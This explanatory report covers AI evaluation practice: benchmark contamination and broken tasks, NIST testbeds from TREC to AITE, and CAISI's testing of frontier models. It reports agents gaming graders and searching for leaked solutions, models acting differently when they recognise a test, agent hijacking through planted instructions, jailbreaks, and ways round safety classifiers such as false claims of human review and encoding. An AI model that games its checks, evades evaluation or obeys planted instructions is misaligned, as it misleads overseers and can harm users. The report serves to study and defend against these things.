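The audit shows that the models had seen some of the tasks, but not how much this raised their scores. OpenAI did find evidence that models were more likely to solve problems they had seen in training, because they knew details that the instructions left out. In one case, the hidden tests required a parameter that the task never clearly asked for. GPT-5.2 supplied it after recalling, in its reasoning, that a later version of the software had introduced it.

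One remedy is to keep the questions secret, as NIST does in AITE. CAISI has also worked with Scale AI on DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions released in October 2026. Scale's head of policy told FedScoop (*Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*) that the data had to be held out because models "overfit" to widely distributed tests. But secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to find mistakes in the questions, and public benchmarks have turned out to contain many.

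### Tasks with wrong answer keys

OpenAI had already tried to remove the faulty tasks from SWE-bench Verified. In 2024, three software engineers independently reviewed each of 1,699 candidate tasks, and OpenAI kept 500. For the 2026 audit, at least six engineers examined each of the 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious faults in 59.4% of those tasks.

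The most common fault, found in 35.5% of the audited tasks, was a hidden test that accepted only one way of solving the problem. One such test required a function named `get_annotation`, which the instructions never mentioned, so a correct repair that used another name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things the instructions didn't include. One task described a single bug, but its tests came from a repair that had fixed three.

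The 59.4% applies only to tasks that a model often failed, where faults are likely to be concentrated. It amounts to about 82 faulty tasks, or 16% of the full benchmark, which is still enough to make the top scores unreliable. If nobody could solve those tasks honestly, a perfect programmer would score about 84%, and the best model had already scored 80.9%.

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, a newer benchmark with longer tasks, and then audited that as well. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes the audit, which covered the benchmark's 731 public tasks. An automatic filter flagged 286 of them for closer review. AI agents working with a researcher judged 200 of these to be broken (27.4% of the public tasks), while human engineers judged 249 to be broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew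 its recommendation.

The best score on those tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If about 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that scored 80.3% must have passed some of the broken ones. In 9.4% of the benchmark, the engineers considered the main fault to be tests so weak that an incomplete repair could pass. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the ranking site Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because models were passing tasks by copying solutions from the projects' own histories.

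Faulty tasks can therefore raise or lower a score, and adding more tasks of the same quality makes the score more precise without correcting the error. The Pro audit suggests that checking now takes less human work, since the agents found many of the same problems as the engineers. But the agents were more lenient, especially about weak tests, and they reviewed only the tasks that the first filter had flagged.

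### Agents that cheat

An agent with tools can also find a way around a task during the test itself. In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, a CAISI research post from late 2025, Hamin and Edelman define cheating as solving a task by exploiting a gap between what the testers meant to measure and how they built the test. The definition doesn't require intent to deceive, which would be hard to establish and doesn't affect the score.

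They distinguish two forms. In *solution contamination*, the agent finds information that reveals the answer, for example on the internet. This can happen even if the task is newer than the model, so a tester who has ruled out contamination in training still has to check for it. In *grader gaming*, the agent satisfies the automatic scorer without doing what the task was meant to require.

CAISI searched its old evaluation logs for solution contamination and grader gaming. Language models reviewed the logs, and people confirmed each case of successful cheating. On Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles, at least 0.3% of the logs contained a success due to cheating. On SWE-bench Verified, at least 0.1% contained a success due to solution contamination and at least 0.2% one due to grader gaming. On CAISI's private version of CVE-Bench, in which agents have to exploit known software flaws, at least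 4.8% of the logs contained a success due to cheating.

Most of these rates are low, but cheating was spread unevenly. NIST's *Examples of cheating in CAISI's agent evaluations* reports that only two of the models tested on Cybench, o3 and GPT-5, cheated successfully, both among the newer and more capable models. Several CVE-Bench tasks had loopholes that more than one model found, and because the benchmark had only 15 tasks, cheating on one can add almost seven points to a model's score. Attempts were much more common than successes. Every model in one comparison tried at least once to guess the answer to a Cybench puzzle without solving it, though none succeeded.

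These figures don't reliably rank models by honesty. CAISI collected the logs for other purposes, the models and number of attempts varied by benchmark, and its reviewers may have missed cases. The models are also more than a year old. If better problem solvers are also better at finding loopholes, as the Cybench result weakly suggests, the rates for current agents could be higher.

CAISI's main recommendation is to read the logs every time a new model takes a test, because the model may cheat in ways earlier models didn't. Occasional spot checks would miss rare behavior, so NIST's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* suggests using several AI reviewers and giving them the intended solution. CAISI found it useful to start with reviewers that flagged too much, then have people check the flagged cases and refine the reviewers' instructions.

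Testers should also close the loopholes they find. CAISI decided to run its coding tests entirely offline. In its cybersecurity tests, agents may still install software and visit a short list of approved sites, because human experts also look things up.

Clear rules also help. CAISI's old instructions for CVE-Bench limited agents to the material provided, although a human researcher would normally download the program's source code to study it. An agent that obeyed would have been at a disadvantage against one that ignored the rule, so the scores would partly have measured obedience. The new instructions allow the download and forbid the shortcuts CAISI wants to prevent. CAISI also recommends enforcing such rules by discarding or failing runs that break them.

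Finally, everyone who uses a benchmark should run it under the same conditions. The documentation for SWE-bench Verified didn't specify whether to allow internet access. CAISI allowed it, then learned from other evaluators' published logs that they did not. CAISI's scores up to that point were not directly comparable with theirs.

### Why a low score does not prove a capability absent

If a model completes a task and the log contains no sign of cheating, the model can do that task, at least in that setup. If it fails, testers know only that it didn't succeed with those tools, those instructions and that amount of effort. Testers call drawing out what a model can do *elicitation*, and they can't tell from the score alone whether a model failed because of poor elicitation or inability.

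The UK AI Security Institute's (AISI's) *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* describes a review of 6,390 logs from its automated safety tests, which found refusals and faults in tool use. An agent that can't get a tool to work scores zero, just like one that doesn't know how to do the task. A tight limit on computing can also make an agent score below its ability, as AISI's cyber ranges showed.

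Too few attempts can also hide a capability. A model that succeeds 5% of the time has a 60% chance of failing ten attempts in a row. Testers who see ten failures can rule out only success rates above about 26%. An attacker may be able to try a hundred times and needs only one success, which is almost certain at 5% per attempt.

Some models can also recognize that they are being tested and behave differently as a result, so their scores may not predict how they behave in ordinary use.

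Testers can make a low score more informative by raising the computing budget until the score stops improving, trying different tools and instructions, testing a version without safeguards, and reading the failed runs to see how close the model came. If the model still fails early and for the same reason each time, that is fairly good evidence that it lacks the capability. This evidence weakens with time because people outside the laboratory keep building better tools around the same model. For dangerous capabilities, a low score is evidence of what the testers could get the model to do, so anyone relying on it needs to know how hard they tried.

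### NIST's draft practices for benchmark tests

NIST has begun to turn these lessons into guidance. On January 30, 2026, it announced a draft, NIST AI 800-2, in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. The draft is a voluntary guide, mainly for technical staff who test language models and agents. It covers only automated benchmarks, which NIST considers particularly useful to organizations short of time, expertise or money.

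The draft divides the work into three stages. Evaluators first define what they want to find out and choose benchmarks that fit. They then set up and run the tests, and finally analyze and report the results. This order is sensible because someone who starts with a popular benchmark may get a precise result that doesn't answer their question.

According to DCOD's *Agents IA* (2026), a French-language account of the draft, evaluators should consider whether performance in the test matches behavior in real use. To detect contamination, they can use *canary strings*, unique sequences of characters that benchmark authors put in their files. A model that can reproduce the string has probably seen the file in training. Evaluators should also record settings such as how much reasoning the model was allowed to do, and limit the computing each agent may use. The account's example is a budget of 500,000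 weighted tokens.

Giving each model the same computing budget makes a comparison fairer, because no model can score higher simply by using more computing. An equal budget is less suitable for measuring the most a model can do, which may take far more computing. Before setting the budget, evaluators have to decide whether they are comparing models or looking for a dangerous capability.

Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) supports the draft's three-stage structure and presents the commenting researchers' own findings on the reliability of agents. In July 2026, an international network of government AI institutes, NAAIMES (2026), published a guide to running evaluations that refers readers to NIST AI 800-2 and other documents for the special problems of testing agents.

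NIST AI 800-2 still appears to be a draft as of December 2026, although its comment period closed on March 31. When NIST sought comments, it said that consistent evaluation practices were "only beginning to emerge" and asked which of its recommendations were already established and which were still new. It also planned guidelines for other kinds of evaluation. On November 24, it released a draft of one of these, SP 2400-801, on measuring how much a model adds to what a person could do without it (*Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*, 2026). Comments are due by February 22, 2027.

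## How have NIST's own testbeds worked, from text search to AITE?

NIST has run public tests of software since at least the early 1990s. Its programs differ in who supplies the data, who runs the system, how NIST scores the output and what it publishes. These choices largely determine which systems a program can test and how much outsiders can trust the results.

### TREC and text search

The Text REtrieval Conference (TREC) is an annual series of tests and workshops for search software. NIST started it in 1992 and, according to NIST's *About TREC*, sponsors it jointly with the Department of Defense. Before TREC, researchers could compare search methods only on small collections of documents. Soboroff's *Shared Data and Community Evaluations* describes a pioneering collection from the 1960s of 1,400 abstracts from aerospace journals and 200 queries. In the 1980s, collections were still no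 larger than about 10,000 documents, because each research group had to pay for its own documents and labels. In 1991 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, asked NIST to build a collection of about a million documents.

The difficulty was making the answer key. To score a search engine, testers need to know which documents are relevant to each query. The first TREC had about 750,000 documents, so a complete key for 50 queries would have taken 37.5 million judgments. At 30 seconds each, that is about 150 years of full-time work for one person.

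NIST avoided this by *pooling*. According to the lecture slides *Test Collections*, the main TREC task worked like this:

1. NIST's assessors write 50 new search topics and send them to the participants, who are universities, laboratories and companies.
2. Participants run their own systems on their own computers and send NIST the top 1,000 documents for each topic.
3. NIST puts the top 100 from each submission into a pool and removes the duplicates.
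4. Assessors judge the documents in the pool, and NIST scores every submission against their judgments.

If 40 systems contribute, the pool holds at most 4,000 documents per topic, and usually far fewer because the systems find many of the same ones. At the same pace, one person could then finish the whole job in less than a year.

One common score is *mean average precision*. Suppose a topic has three relevant documents and a system ranks them first, third and sixth. At each of these positions, the scorer calculates the share of documents so far that are relevant, which gives 1/1, 2/3 and 3/6. The average for the topic is 0.72, and the system's score is the mean of these averages over all topics. Systems score higher when they rank relevant documents near the top.

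Pooling also made cheating hard. Participants had the documents but couldn't train their systems on the relevance judgments, because the assessors hadn't made them yet. This protection ends once NIST releases the judgments, since later systems can learn from them. Gaps in the pool may also put later systems at a disadvantage. Scorers normally treat unjudged documents as irrelevant, so a new method would get no credit for finding good documents that all the older systems missed.

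Few testing programs have an estimate of their economic return, but TREC does. In 2008, NIST commissioned one from RTI International, a research institute. Rowe, Wood and colleagues (2010), in *Economic Impact Assessment of NIST’s Text REtrieval Conference (TREC) Program*, compared what happened from 1991 to 2009 with an imagined history in which no public agency had supported TREC. They interviewed researchers and surveyed 404 people, 93 of them in the United States, asking how much TREC's resources were worth to them, a method economists call *contingent valuation*. The American companies in the sample accounted for 58% of US corporate spending on search research in 2008, and the American universities for 47% of university spending. Rowe and colleagues calculated the benefits both for the respondents' organizations alone and for the whole American field.

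| 1991–2009, in 2009 dollars | Respondents only | Whole field (extrapolated) |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits | $105 million | $153 million |
| Costs, including users' costs | $30 million | $30 million |
| Benefits, discounted at 7% a year | $53.3 million | $80.7 million |
| Costs, discounted at 7% a year | $15.9 million | $15.9 million |
| Benefit per dollar of cost | $3.35 | $5.07 |

The costs are more certain than the benefits. In most years TREC cost its sponsors between $1.2 million and $2.2 million, which is little for a program that supplied a whole field with data. The benefit estimates rest on the opinions of people who used TREC, 83% of whom had attended its workshops, and they could name a generous figure without having to pay it. The result also depends heavily on what would have happened without TREC. If a university consortium or a large company would have built a similar collection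 a few years later, TREC's contribution was smaller.

On the other hand, the ratio counts only benefits to researchers and leaves out everyone who uses a search engine. Rowe and colleagues estimated separately that Americans would have spent up to 3.15 billion more hours searching the web between 1999 and 2009 without TREC. This is much shakier, since it comes from asking researchers how much web search had improved and what share of the improvement was due to TREC. (Their average answers were that searching had become 215% faster and that TREC deserved 32% of the credit. Rowe and colleagues treat 215% faster as roughly half the time, but it would be about a third.)

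Three researchers reran successive versions of search systems on TREC's original 1992 collection and found that most had improved significantly by 1997, with their own system improving by 20% to 25% a year. Using the same collection made the versions comparable, but it can't show how much of the progress TREC caused. Hal Varian, Google's chief economist, credited TREC with having "revitalized research on information retrieval". But he told Rowe and colleagues that its influence on web search had faded from the early 2000s, when its collections fell behind those of the search companies in size.

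### Face recognition

Participants in TREC run their own systems, but developers in NIST's face recognition tests send their software to NIST, which runs it on images the developers never see. The program is now called the Face Recognition Technology Evaluation (FRTE), formerly the Face Recognition Vendor Test. It has two main parts. In *1:1 verification*, the software decides whether two photos show the same person, as at a passport gate. In *1:N identification*, it searches for one face in a gallery of many, as when police try to identify a suspect.

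Most of the images come from government collections, such as mugshots, that NIST can't publish. NIST (2020) acknowledged that one set came from the internet and so was not truly secret, although developers did not know which images were in it. Developers can submit new versions as they finish them, and NIST updates its reports as results come in.

Because NIST kept the question the same, it could measure progress over several years. It found "massive gains in accuracy" between 2013 and 2018, and by 2018 algorithms from at least 28 developers beat the best one from late 2013. With good portrait photos, the most accurate algorithms failed to find a matching entry in a gallery of 12 million people less than 0.2% of the time. A person still had to check the match for at least 10% of images, mainly poor-quality photos and photos of people who had aged a lot. Developers largely replaced their older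 methods with deep neural networks during those years, but NIST didn't need to change the test because it scored only the matches, not how the software found them.

An average accuracy can hide large differences between groups of people. NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2019) measured these differences using mugshots labeled by race and other photos labeled by country of birth, the latter from 24 countries with relatively little long-distance immigration. The rate of false positives, in which the software matches two different people, often varied between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100. It was generally highest for people from East Asia and from West and East Africa and lowest for people from Eastern Europe. Several algorithms developed in China did well on East Asian faces, which suggests that training data was part of the cause. The rate of false negatives, in which the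 software misses a true match, varied much less.

These differences matter because a false positive in a police search may lead officers to an innocent person. The differences varied greatly between products, and Defense Daily's *NIST Study Finds Demographics Make A Difference In Face Recognition Algorithms* reported that the more accurate algorithms generally made fewer errors. A buyer therefore needs the figures for a particular algorithm. The 2019 results are too old to describe current products, but NIST's *FRTE Demographics* has a table, last updated in March 2025, of how both error rates vary by age, sex and race for individual verification algorithms. Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* reported that demographic gaps were shrinking in software that estimates a person's age, which is a different task from recognizing a face.

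The rankings have commercial value. Biometric Update's *ROC highlights facial recognition algorithm's consistent performance in NIST tests* reports that in 2025 the company ROC claimed the top spot among American developers. In August 2026, IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced "top performance" in identification. These are the companies' own descriptions, and because there are several tests and image sets, more than one company can find a category in which it leads. Still, the announcements show why developers keep sending NIST their software, even though NIST cannot require it.

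### Dioptra and ARIA

TREC and the face recognition tests measure how well a system performs a known task. NIST designed two later programs, Dioptra and ARIA, to look at what happens when someone attacks a system or uses it in an unplanned way.

Dioptra is free software that lets people run such tests themselves. NIST first built it mainly for image classifiers. In a typical experiment, the user measures a classifier's accuracy on ordinary images, then alters the pixels slightly to mislead it and measures the accuracy again. The user can then add a defense, such as training the classifier on altered images, and repeat the attack. Dioptra records the model, data, attack and settings so someone else can rerun the experiment. The user supplies the model and data and decides whether to publish anything, so Dioptra does not produce a public ranking. The version NIST released in July 2024 worked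 most readily with models that users could download, and many of the leading commercial models could not be downloaded.

ARIA, short for Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI, tests complete applications built on language models and brings in human users. *NIST Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Pilot Evaluation Plan* (Schwartz, Fiscus and colleagues, 2024) sets out three levels of testing: *model testing*, in which testers send prepared prompts to check that the application does what its developer claims; red-teaming; and *field testing*, in which ordinary users try the application for everyday purposes. The pilot used harmless stand-ins for real risks. In one scenario, the application had to discuss a television series without giving away the plot, much as a company chatbot must avoid revealing confidential information. The others involved planning meals and giving travel advice.

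Testing one application at all three levels is a good idea, because a rule that red-teamers can break with an hour's effort may never fail in ordinary use, or may fail constantly. Testing at a single level would not show which is true. The disadvantage is that testers have to recruit users and judge whole conversations, and may have to repeat both for a new version of the application. NIST planned the pilot as a trial of the method, and evidence that an application does not reveal a television plot is at most weak evidence that it would protect medical records.

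### AITE

With the Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE), NIST returned to secret data and narrow tasks. It had already used a similar design to test video software that developers built to detect 37 kinds of activity (NIST, 2019). NIST ran these systems on secret footage with its own hardware and posted the scores on a public leaderboard. AITE extends this approach to general models and many subjects.

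The program, which NIST (2026) announced on July 27, has two kinds of participants. *Data providers* submit an original dataset that nobody else can access, along with a task to perform on it, and learn how well leading models do. *Model providers* submit a model and learn how it compares with others on data it can't have been trained on. This division makes sense because a hospital or physics laboratory may have excellent unpublished data but no staff who can run a fair comparison, while a developer can't easily get such data. NIST protects both the data and the models as controlled unclassified information, a federal category for sensitive material that is not secret.

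The three initial tasks all involve images:

| | Quantum science | Genomics | Public safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the model sees | A patch of a diagram of a quantum dot, a tiny device that traps electrons | An image of DNA sequencing data and a list of supposed variants | Three frames from a video |
| What it must answer | The probability of no dot, one dot or two | Whether the whole list is correct | Whether an emergency is taking place |
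| Number of trials | 641 | 10,000 | 3,000 |
| Source of the answers | An algorithm, with four experts checking | Several sequencing methods, with experts confirming | People who watched the scripted videos |
| Score (lower is better) | Mean squared error | Average of two error rates | Weighted cost of misses and false alarms |

Each task is a small part of a real job. Physicists have to adjust a quantum dot's voltages by trial and error, which is impractical for a machine with many dots. A model that can read the diagrams might eventually do the tuning. The genomics task could help build the reference data that laboratories use to check their tests. The public safety task is the least realistic of the three because the emergencies are acted.

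NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* gives August 2026 as the start of the evaluation period. As of August 14, NIST had published scores for one model, which it calls "Example Model 1". The *AITE Overview* describes it as an open-source model released in fall 2025. *AITE Test Results* lists its scores as 0.27 on the quantum task, 0.56 on genomics and 0.07 on public safety. The scoring rules complicate the obvious reading of these scores as two poor results and one excellent one.

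For the quantum task, NIST (2026) squares the difference between each of the model's three probabilities and the correct one, then averages the squares. A model that ignored the image and always gave each answer a probability of one third would score at most 0.22, so the example model, at about 0.27, did worse than blind guessing. But it may still have learned something from the images. If the correct probabilities are all close to 0 or 1, a model that always gives one answer a probability of 1 and is right 60% of the time also scores about 0.27. Such a model would be badly overconfident but right much more often than a guesser. The score alone can't distinguish it from a model that learned nothing from the images.

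On genomics, a model that always gave the same answer or guessed at random would score 0.5. The example model scored 0.56, which is worse, and the confidence interval of 0.55 to 0.57 makes bad luck an unlikely explanation. NIST (2026) deliberately chose difficult regions of the genome, which could explain a score near 0.5 but not one reliably above it. The model may have followed a misleading visual cue or misunderstood the question, and someone would have to read its answers to find out.

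The public safety score is the most puzzling. NIST (2026) assumes that only 1% of real footage shows an emergency and makes one false alarm 20 times as costly as one missed emergency. This is a surprising choice, although a dispatcher with hundreds of cameras would soon ignore a system that kept raising false alarms. After adjusting the cost so that a system that never raises an alarm scores 1, the formula becomes

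score = P(miss) + 1,980 × P(false alarm)

where P(miss) is the share of emergencies the model misses and P(false alarm) is the share of harmless scenes it flags. Even one false alarm in 3,000 trials would add about 0.66. If the published 0.07 comes from this formula, the model raised no false alarms at all and missed about 7% of the emergencies, which is impressive. However, NIST's results table calls the figure only a "Detection Cost Function Value". If it is the cost before the adjustment, a system that never raised an alarm would score 0.01 and beat the model easily. Publishing the numbers of misses and false alarms would settle the question.

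These results come from one example model, and NIST makes no broader claim for them. In its FAQ for AITE, NIST warns that scores on the program's tasks should not be expected to carry over to new data and tasks. Some generalization may become possible once there are many datasets.

That is the purpose of the expansion NIST (2026) planned in its road map. In the initial phase, AITE accepts very few outside tests and models, mainly to work out its procedures. It will accept a small number in the second phase and a large number in the third, then continue to grow. NIST hopes eventually to have hundreds of tests and to automate the whole process. The road map gives no dates, and the pace will depend on capacity and on how many organizations take part. For now, NIST tests models in the order they arrive and chooses datasets by how useful they are and how easy they are to add.

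### Do the old conditions still hold?

The five programs divide the work in different ways:

| Program | Who supplies the data | Who runs the system | What NIST publishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| TREC | NIST, with participants' results deciding what it labels | Participants | Scores, papers and reusable test collections |
| Face recognition | NIST, from mostly secret images | NIST | Updated error rates for each algorithm |
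| Dioptra | The user | The user | The software |
| ARIA | Testers, red-teamers and ordinary users | Its developer, for testers to use | Methods and findings |
| AITE | Outside data providers and NIST | NIST | A leaderboard with measures of uncertainty |

TREC and the face recognition tests have lasted longest. Both had a task that stayed the same long enough to measure progress, a score that participants accepted, and something easy for participants to submit, either search results or a finished program. All three are harder to arrange for general-purpose models and agents.

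Face matching is a stable task, because people will want to do it in ten years much as they do now, but they keep finding new uses for general-purpose models. AITE therefore tests narrow jobs, such as reading quantum dot diagrams. The results show clearly how well a model does that job but almost nothing about the model as a whole. Tasks also become too easy. NIST plans to make AITE's tests harder as models improve, but to measure progress it will also have to keep running the old versions, as researchers did with the 1992 TREC collection. Varian's complaint about web search is a warning that a test can stay stable while the technology moves on. For agents, the task may never have been stable, because the websites and software they work with keep changing. A replica keeps the environment fixed but gradually goes out of date.

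Participants in a face recognition test can agree on the score because two photos either show the same person or they don't. Relevance in a search is a matter of judgment, but TREC's participants accepted the assessors' decisions and helped improve the method. Agents are harder to score because an agent may make a serious mistake along the way and still reach the correct result. NIST seems aware of this limit. *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices for Automated AI Benchmark* (Smith, 2026) reports that the agency's draft guidance describes benchmarks as best for tasks that are structured, verifiable and stable, and less suitable for tasks that are subjective, change or involve a person.

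TREC's practice of judging answers after systems have produced them could help with such tasks. Testers could collect the work of many agents and have experts judge it, instead of writing one correct answer in advance. But these judgments would be harder to reuse than TREC's. Once a TREC assessor had marked a document relevant, that judgment applied to every later system that found the same document. Two agents rarely take exactly the same steps, so a person, or at least another model, has to judge each new run.

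Developers give NIST their face recognition algorithms as finished programs, which it can keep. This allowed NIST to study demographic differences in 2019 using software that developers had submitted for ordinary accuracy tests. Developers of open models can hand them over in the same way. A leading commercial model usually runs on its developer's own computers, and the developer may be unwilling to hand it over. NIST could send its test questions to those computers instead, but the secrecy of the test would then depend on the developer not keeping them. An agent is even harder to hand over because it may depend on outside services that NIST can't copy. CAISI tests leading models under separate agreements with their developers, and those agreements address a different set of risks.

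Developers also need a reason to take part. TREC gave participants large test collections to keep, and 85% of the American respondents who had used the collections told Rowe and colleagues that they were very important for research. Face recognition companies can use a good NIST score to win customers. AITE can't give away its data without ruining the test, and a developer whose model writes software for banks may not gain many customers from a good score on genome images. A small company that makes a specialized model for laboratories would have much more to gain. Unless buyers come to care about AITE's tests, AITE may attract specialized and open models sooner than the commercial models that most people use.

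## How does CAISI test advanced models, and what has it found?

CAISI can test the leading American models because their developers have agreed to let it. It has published detailed results for only a few of those tests. Most of its published assessments are of Chinese models, which it can usually download without needing permission.

### The agreements with developers

Anthropic and OpenAI signed the first agreements in August 2024. ANSI's *Supporting AI Safety, U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements* (2024) describes them as a framework for access to each company's major new models before and after release, and for joint research on measuring and reducing risks. Jackson (2024) notes in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* that the agreements were memoranda of understanding and not legally binding.

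On May 5, 2026, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI also agreed to let CAISI test their models. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had renegotiated their agreements to match the AI Action Plan. The article describes these five companies as all the major frontier developers, which leaves out Meta.

The terms that NIST announced in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* cover testing before release, testing after release and joint research. They also provide for the classified testing mentioned earlier, and developers often supply models with weakened safeguards. Experts from other agencies give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group that CAISI convenes. Microsoft's agreement also covers assessing its safeguards, according to a company statement in Fox Business' *Trump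 admin to review AI models from Google, Microsoft, xAI*. Any resulting product improvements are voluntary, and nothing in the announced terms lets CAISI delay a release. (Executive Order 14409, signed the following month, created a separate process for models with strong cyber capabilities.)

NIST also announced that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, which suggests that early access had become routine. The total doesn't show how many different models CAISI tested, since several versions of one model may count separately. It also doesn't show how long a typical evaluation took, what CAISI found, or whether any developer changed a model as a result.

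The published record covers little of this. NIST's list of CAISI publications up to mid-2026 includes only two pre-release tests of American models, both from 2024. In late November 2026, the newest assessment featured on CAISI's page was from July. CAISI has good reasons to keep some results private, such as a finding that a model can help make a weapon. But outsiders can't tell from the published record whether its evaluations are thorough or superficial.

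### Testing o1, from access to report

The most fully documented pre-release test is the one CAISI and the UK's AISI ran on OpenAI's o1 in late 2024. The model is long obsolete, but NIST's *US AISI and UK AISI Joint Pre-Deployment Test* (2024) shows how such an evaluation works.

Before release, OpenAI gave the two institutes access for a limited period to a version without all the safeguards it planned for the public one. The institutes chose to test it in three subjects (cyberattacks, biology, and software and AI development) and compare it with four existing models. They ran separate tests and discussed their methods and results with each other.

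Many of the tests required turning the model into an agent. The testers' software sent o1 a description of the task, a list of tools and a record of its steps so far. The model replied with a command, and the software ran it on an isolated virtual machine and included the output in the next message. This continued until o1 submitted an answer or ran out of steps.

The testers first ran an early version of o1 on a small set of practice tasks and read the results. It had trouble calling tools and formatting its output, so they adjusted the prompts and added simple ways to recover from errors. They then ran the full tests, found remaining problems, used the practice tasks to fix what they could, and ran everything again. Without these fixes, the scores would have partly reflected o1's formatting errors.

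For its cyber test, CAISI used the 40 hacking puzzles of Cybench. Each model had ten attempts at each puzzle, with up to 100 messages per attempt, and a puzzle counted as solved if any attempt succeeded. o1 solved 18 puzzles (45%), against 14 for the best comparison model. All the models faced the same puzzles, and o1 solved every puzzle that any of the others solved plus three more, so the gap is less likely to be chance than the standard errors of about eight percentage points alone would suggest. The three extra puzzles were all cryptography puzzles. o1 solved one of them in all ten attempts, another in three attempts and the last in only one.

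Cybench also records how long the first human team took to solve each puzzle. None of the models solved any of the 16 puzzles that took people more than 75 minutes. This result indicates the models' limits better than the percentages do. Specialists from the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency then read the logs and commented on how realistic the puzzles were.

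The institutes had tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in much the same way a few weeks earlier. The main scores come from NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* and its counterpart, *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*:

| Test | Upgraded Sonnet | Best comparison model | o1 | Best comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench (CAISI) | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
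| Apprentice-level hacking (AISI) | 36% | 29% | 36% | 46% |
| Improving a machine-learning model (CAISI) | 57% | 48% | 48% | 49% |
| Software engineering (AISI) | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
| General reasoning (AISI) | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

The second row shows how fragile such scores are. The comparison model that scored 46% in the o1 test was the same upgraded Sonnet that had scored 36% a month before. Neither report explains the change. With only 13 tasks at this level in the o1 test, ten points is little more than one task. (The o1 report's opening summary also gives o1 46% on this test, apparently by mistake, since its results section has 36%.)

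In biology, o1 without tools did worse than human experts in every category of questions except reading tables from research papers. It did better when given software for analyzing DNA and protein sequences. AISI withheld its own biology findings.

The institutes shared their findings with OpenAI before it released the model on December 5, and published them on December 18. Neither institute made a recommendation about the release, and they warned readers not to treat the results as a sign that the model was "safe or appropriate for release". They had also spent much less on each task than a human expert would have cost, so a determined user might have got better results from the model.

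The evaluation of Sonnet included a fourth subject, safeguards. CAISI tried publicly available jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model answer requests it should refuse, and most of them worked.

### Agents misled by planted instructions

Other testers can probably learn the most from CAISI's work on agent hijacking. In January 2025, CAISI published *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, which describes experiments with agents running on the upgraded Sonnet. The experiments built on AgentDojo, a free testbed from ETH Zurich with simulated office, travel, messaging and banking tools.

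The best of the attacks that came with AgentDojo succeeded against Sonnet only 11% of the time. CAISI and AISI then held a red-team exercise to develop attacks specifically for Sonnet. They developed the attacks on some of the office tasks and tested them on others they had set aside, where the best new attack succeeded 81% of the time. The model and the type of task were the same, so the 11% mostly reflected how poorly the old attacks suited Sonnet. The new attacks also worked in the travel, messaging and banking settings, which suggests that an attacker doesn't need to know much about the victim's software.

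CAISI also found that repeating attacks raised their average success rate from 57% with one attempt to 80% with 25. It tested five malicious tasks, ranging from sending a harmless email to stealing files and demanding a ransom. If every attack had a 57% chance on every attempt, nearly all of them would have worked within 25 tries, so some must have had almost no chance against Sonnet while others worked most of the time. The average also doesn't reflect how much damage each task would do. Running a malicious program was among the easier tasks to trigger and among the most harmful, since it can give the attacker control of the user's computer.

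About a year later, CAISI helped analyze a public competition run by the security company Gray Swan, in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents based on 13 frontier models. NIST's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports at least one successful attack on every model. Attack success rates varied widely between models, and more capable models were not consistently safer. Attacks that worked on the most resistant models often worked on less resistant ones, but the reverse was rare. A tester with little time should therefore develop attacks on a resistant model first and then try them on the rest.

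Two developers have described how this kind of testing changed their products. In July 2025, CAISI found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI's web-browsing agent. CAISI first thought the flaws were useless to an attacker because other protections blocked their use. It then combined them with a hijacking attack and got past those protections about half the time. An attacker could have controlled the computer the agent was using and impersonated the user on websites where they were logged in. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the company fixed the flaws within one business day.

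Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes tests of the company's classifiers, programs that screen for dangerous requests and answers. Government testers found that they could bypass an early version by falsely claiming that a human had reviewed the material. Another attack, which disguised harmful conversations by encoding them, led Anthropic to redesign the system instead of patching it. The company had given the testers unprotected models, design documents and the classifiers' live scores, which showed how close each attempt came to succeeding. Anthropic doesn't separate CAISI's discoveries from AISI's, and both Anthropic and the government testers had an interest in presenting the collaboration as a success. But a flaw that a developer admits and fixes is better evidence that testing is useful than a count of evaluations.

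### The assessments of Chinese models

The AI Action Plan directed CAISI to evaluate Chinese frontier models and publish the results. CAISI began with three models from DeepSeek, which it compared with four American models (GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, gpt-oss and Claude Opus 4) on 19 benchmarks. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* (September 2025) reports that the best American model solved over 20% more of the software and cyber tasks than the best DeepSeek model.

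The differences in security were much larger. Agents based on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as the American frontier models to follow planted instructions. With a common jailbreak, that model answered 94% of openly malicious requests, against 8% for the American models. CAISI also found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Communist Party narratives as the American models did.

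Four more assessments followed by the end of July 2026:

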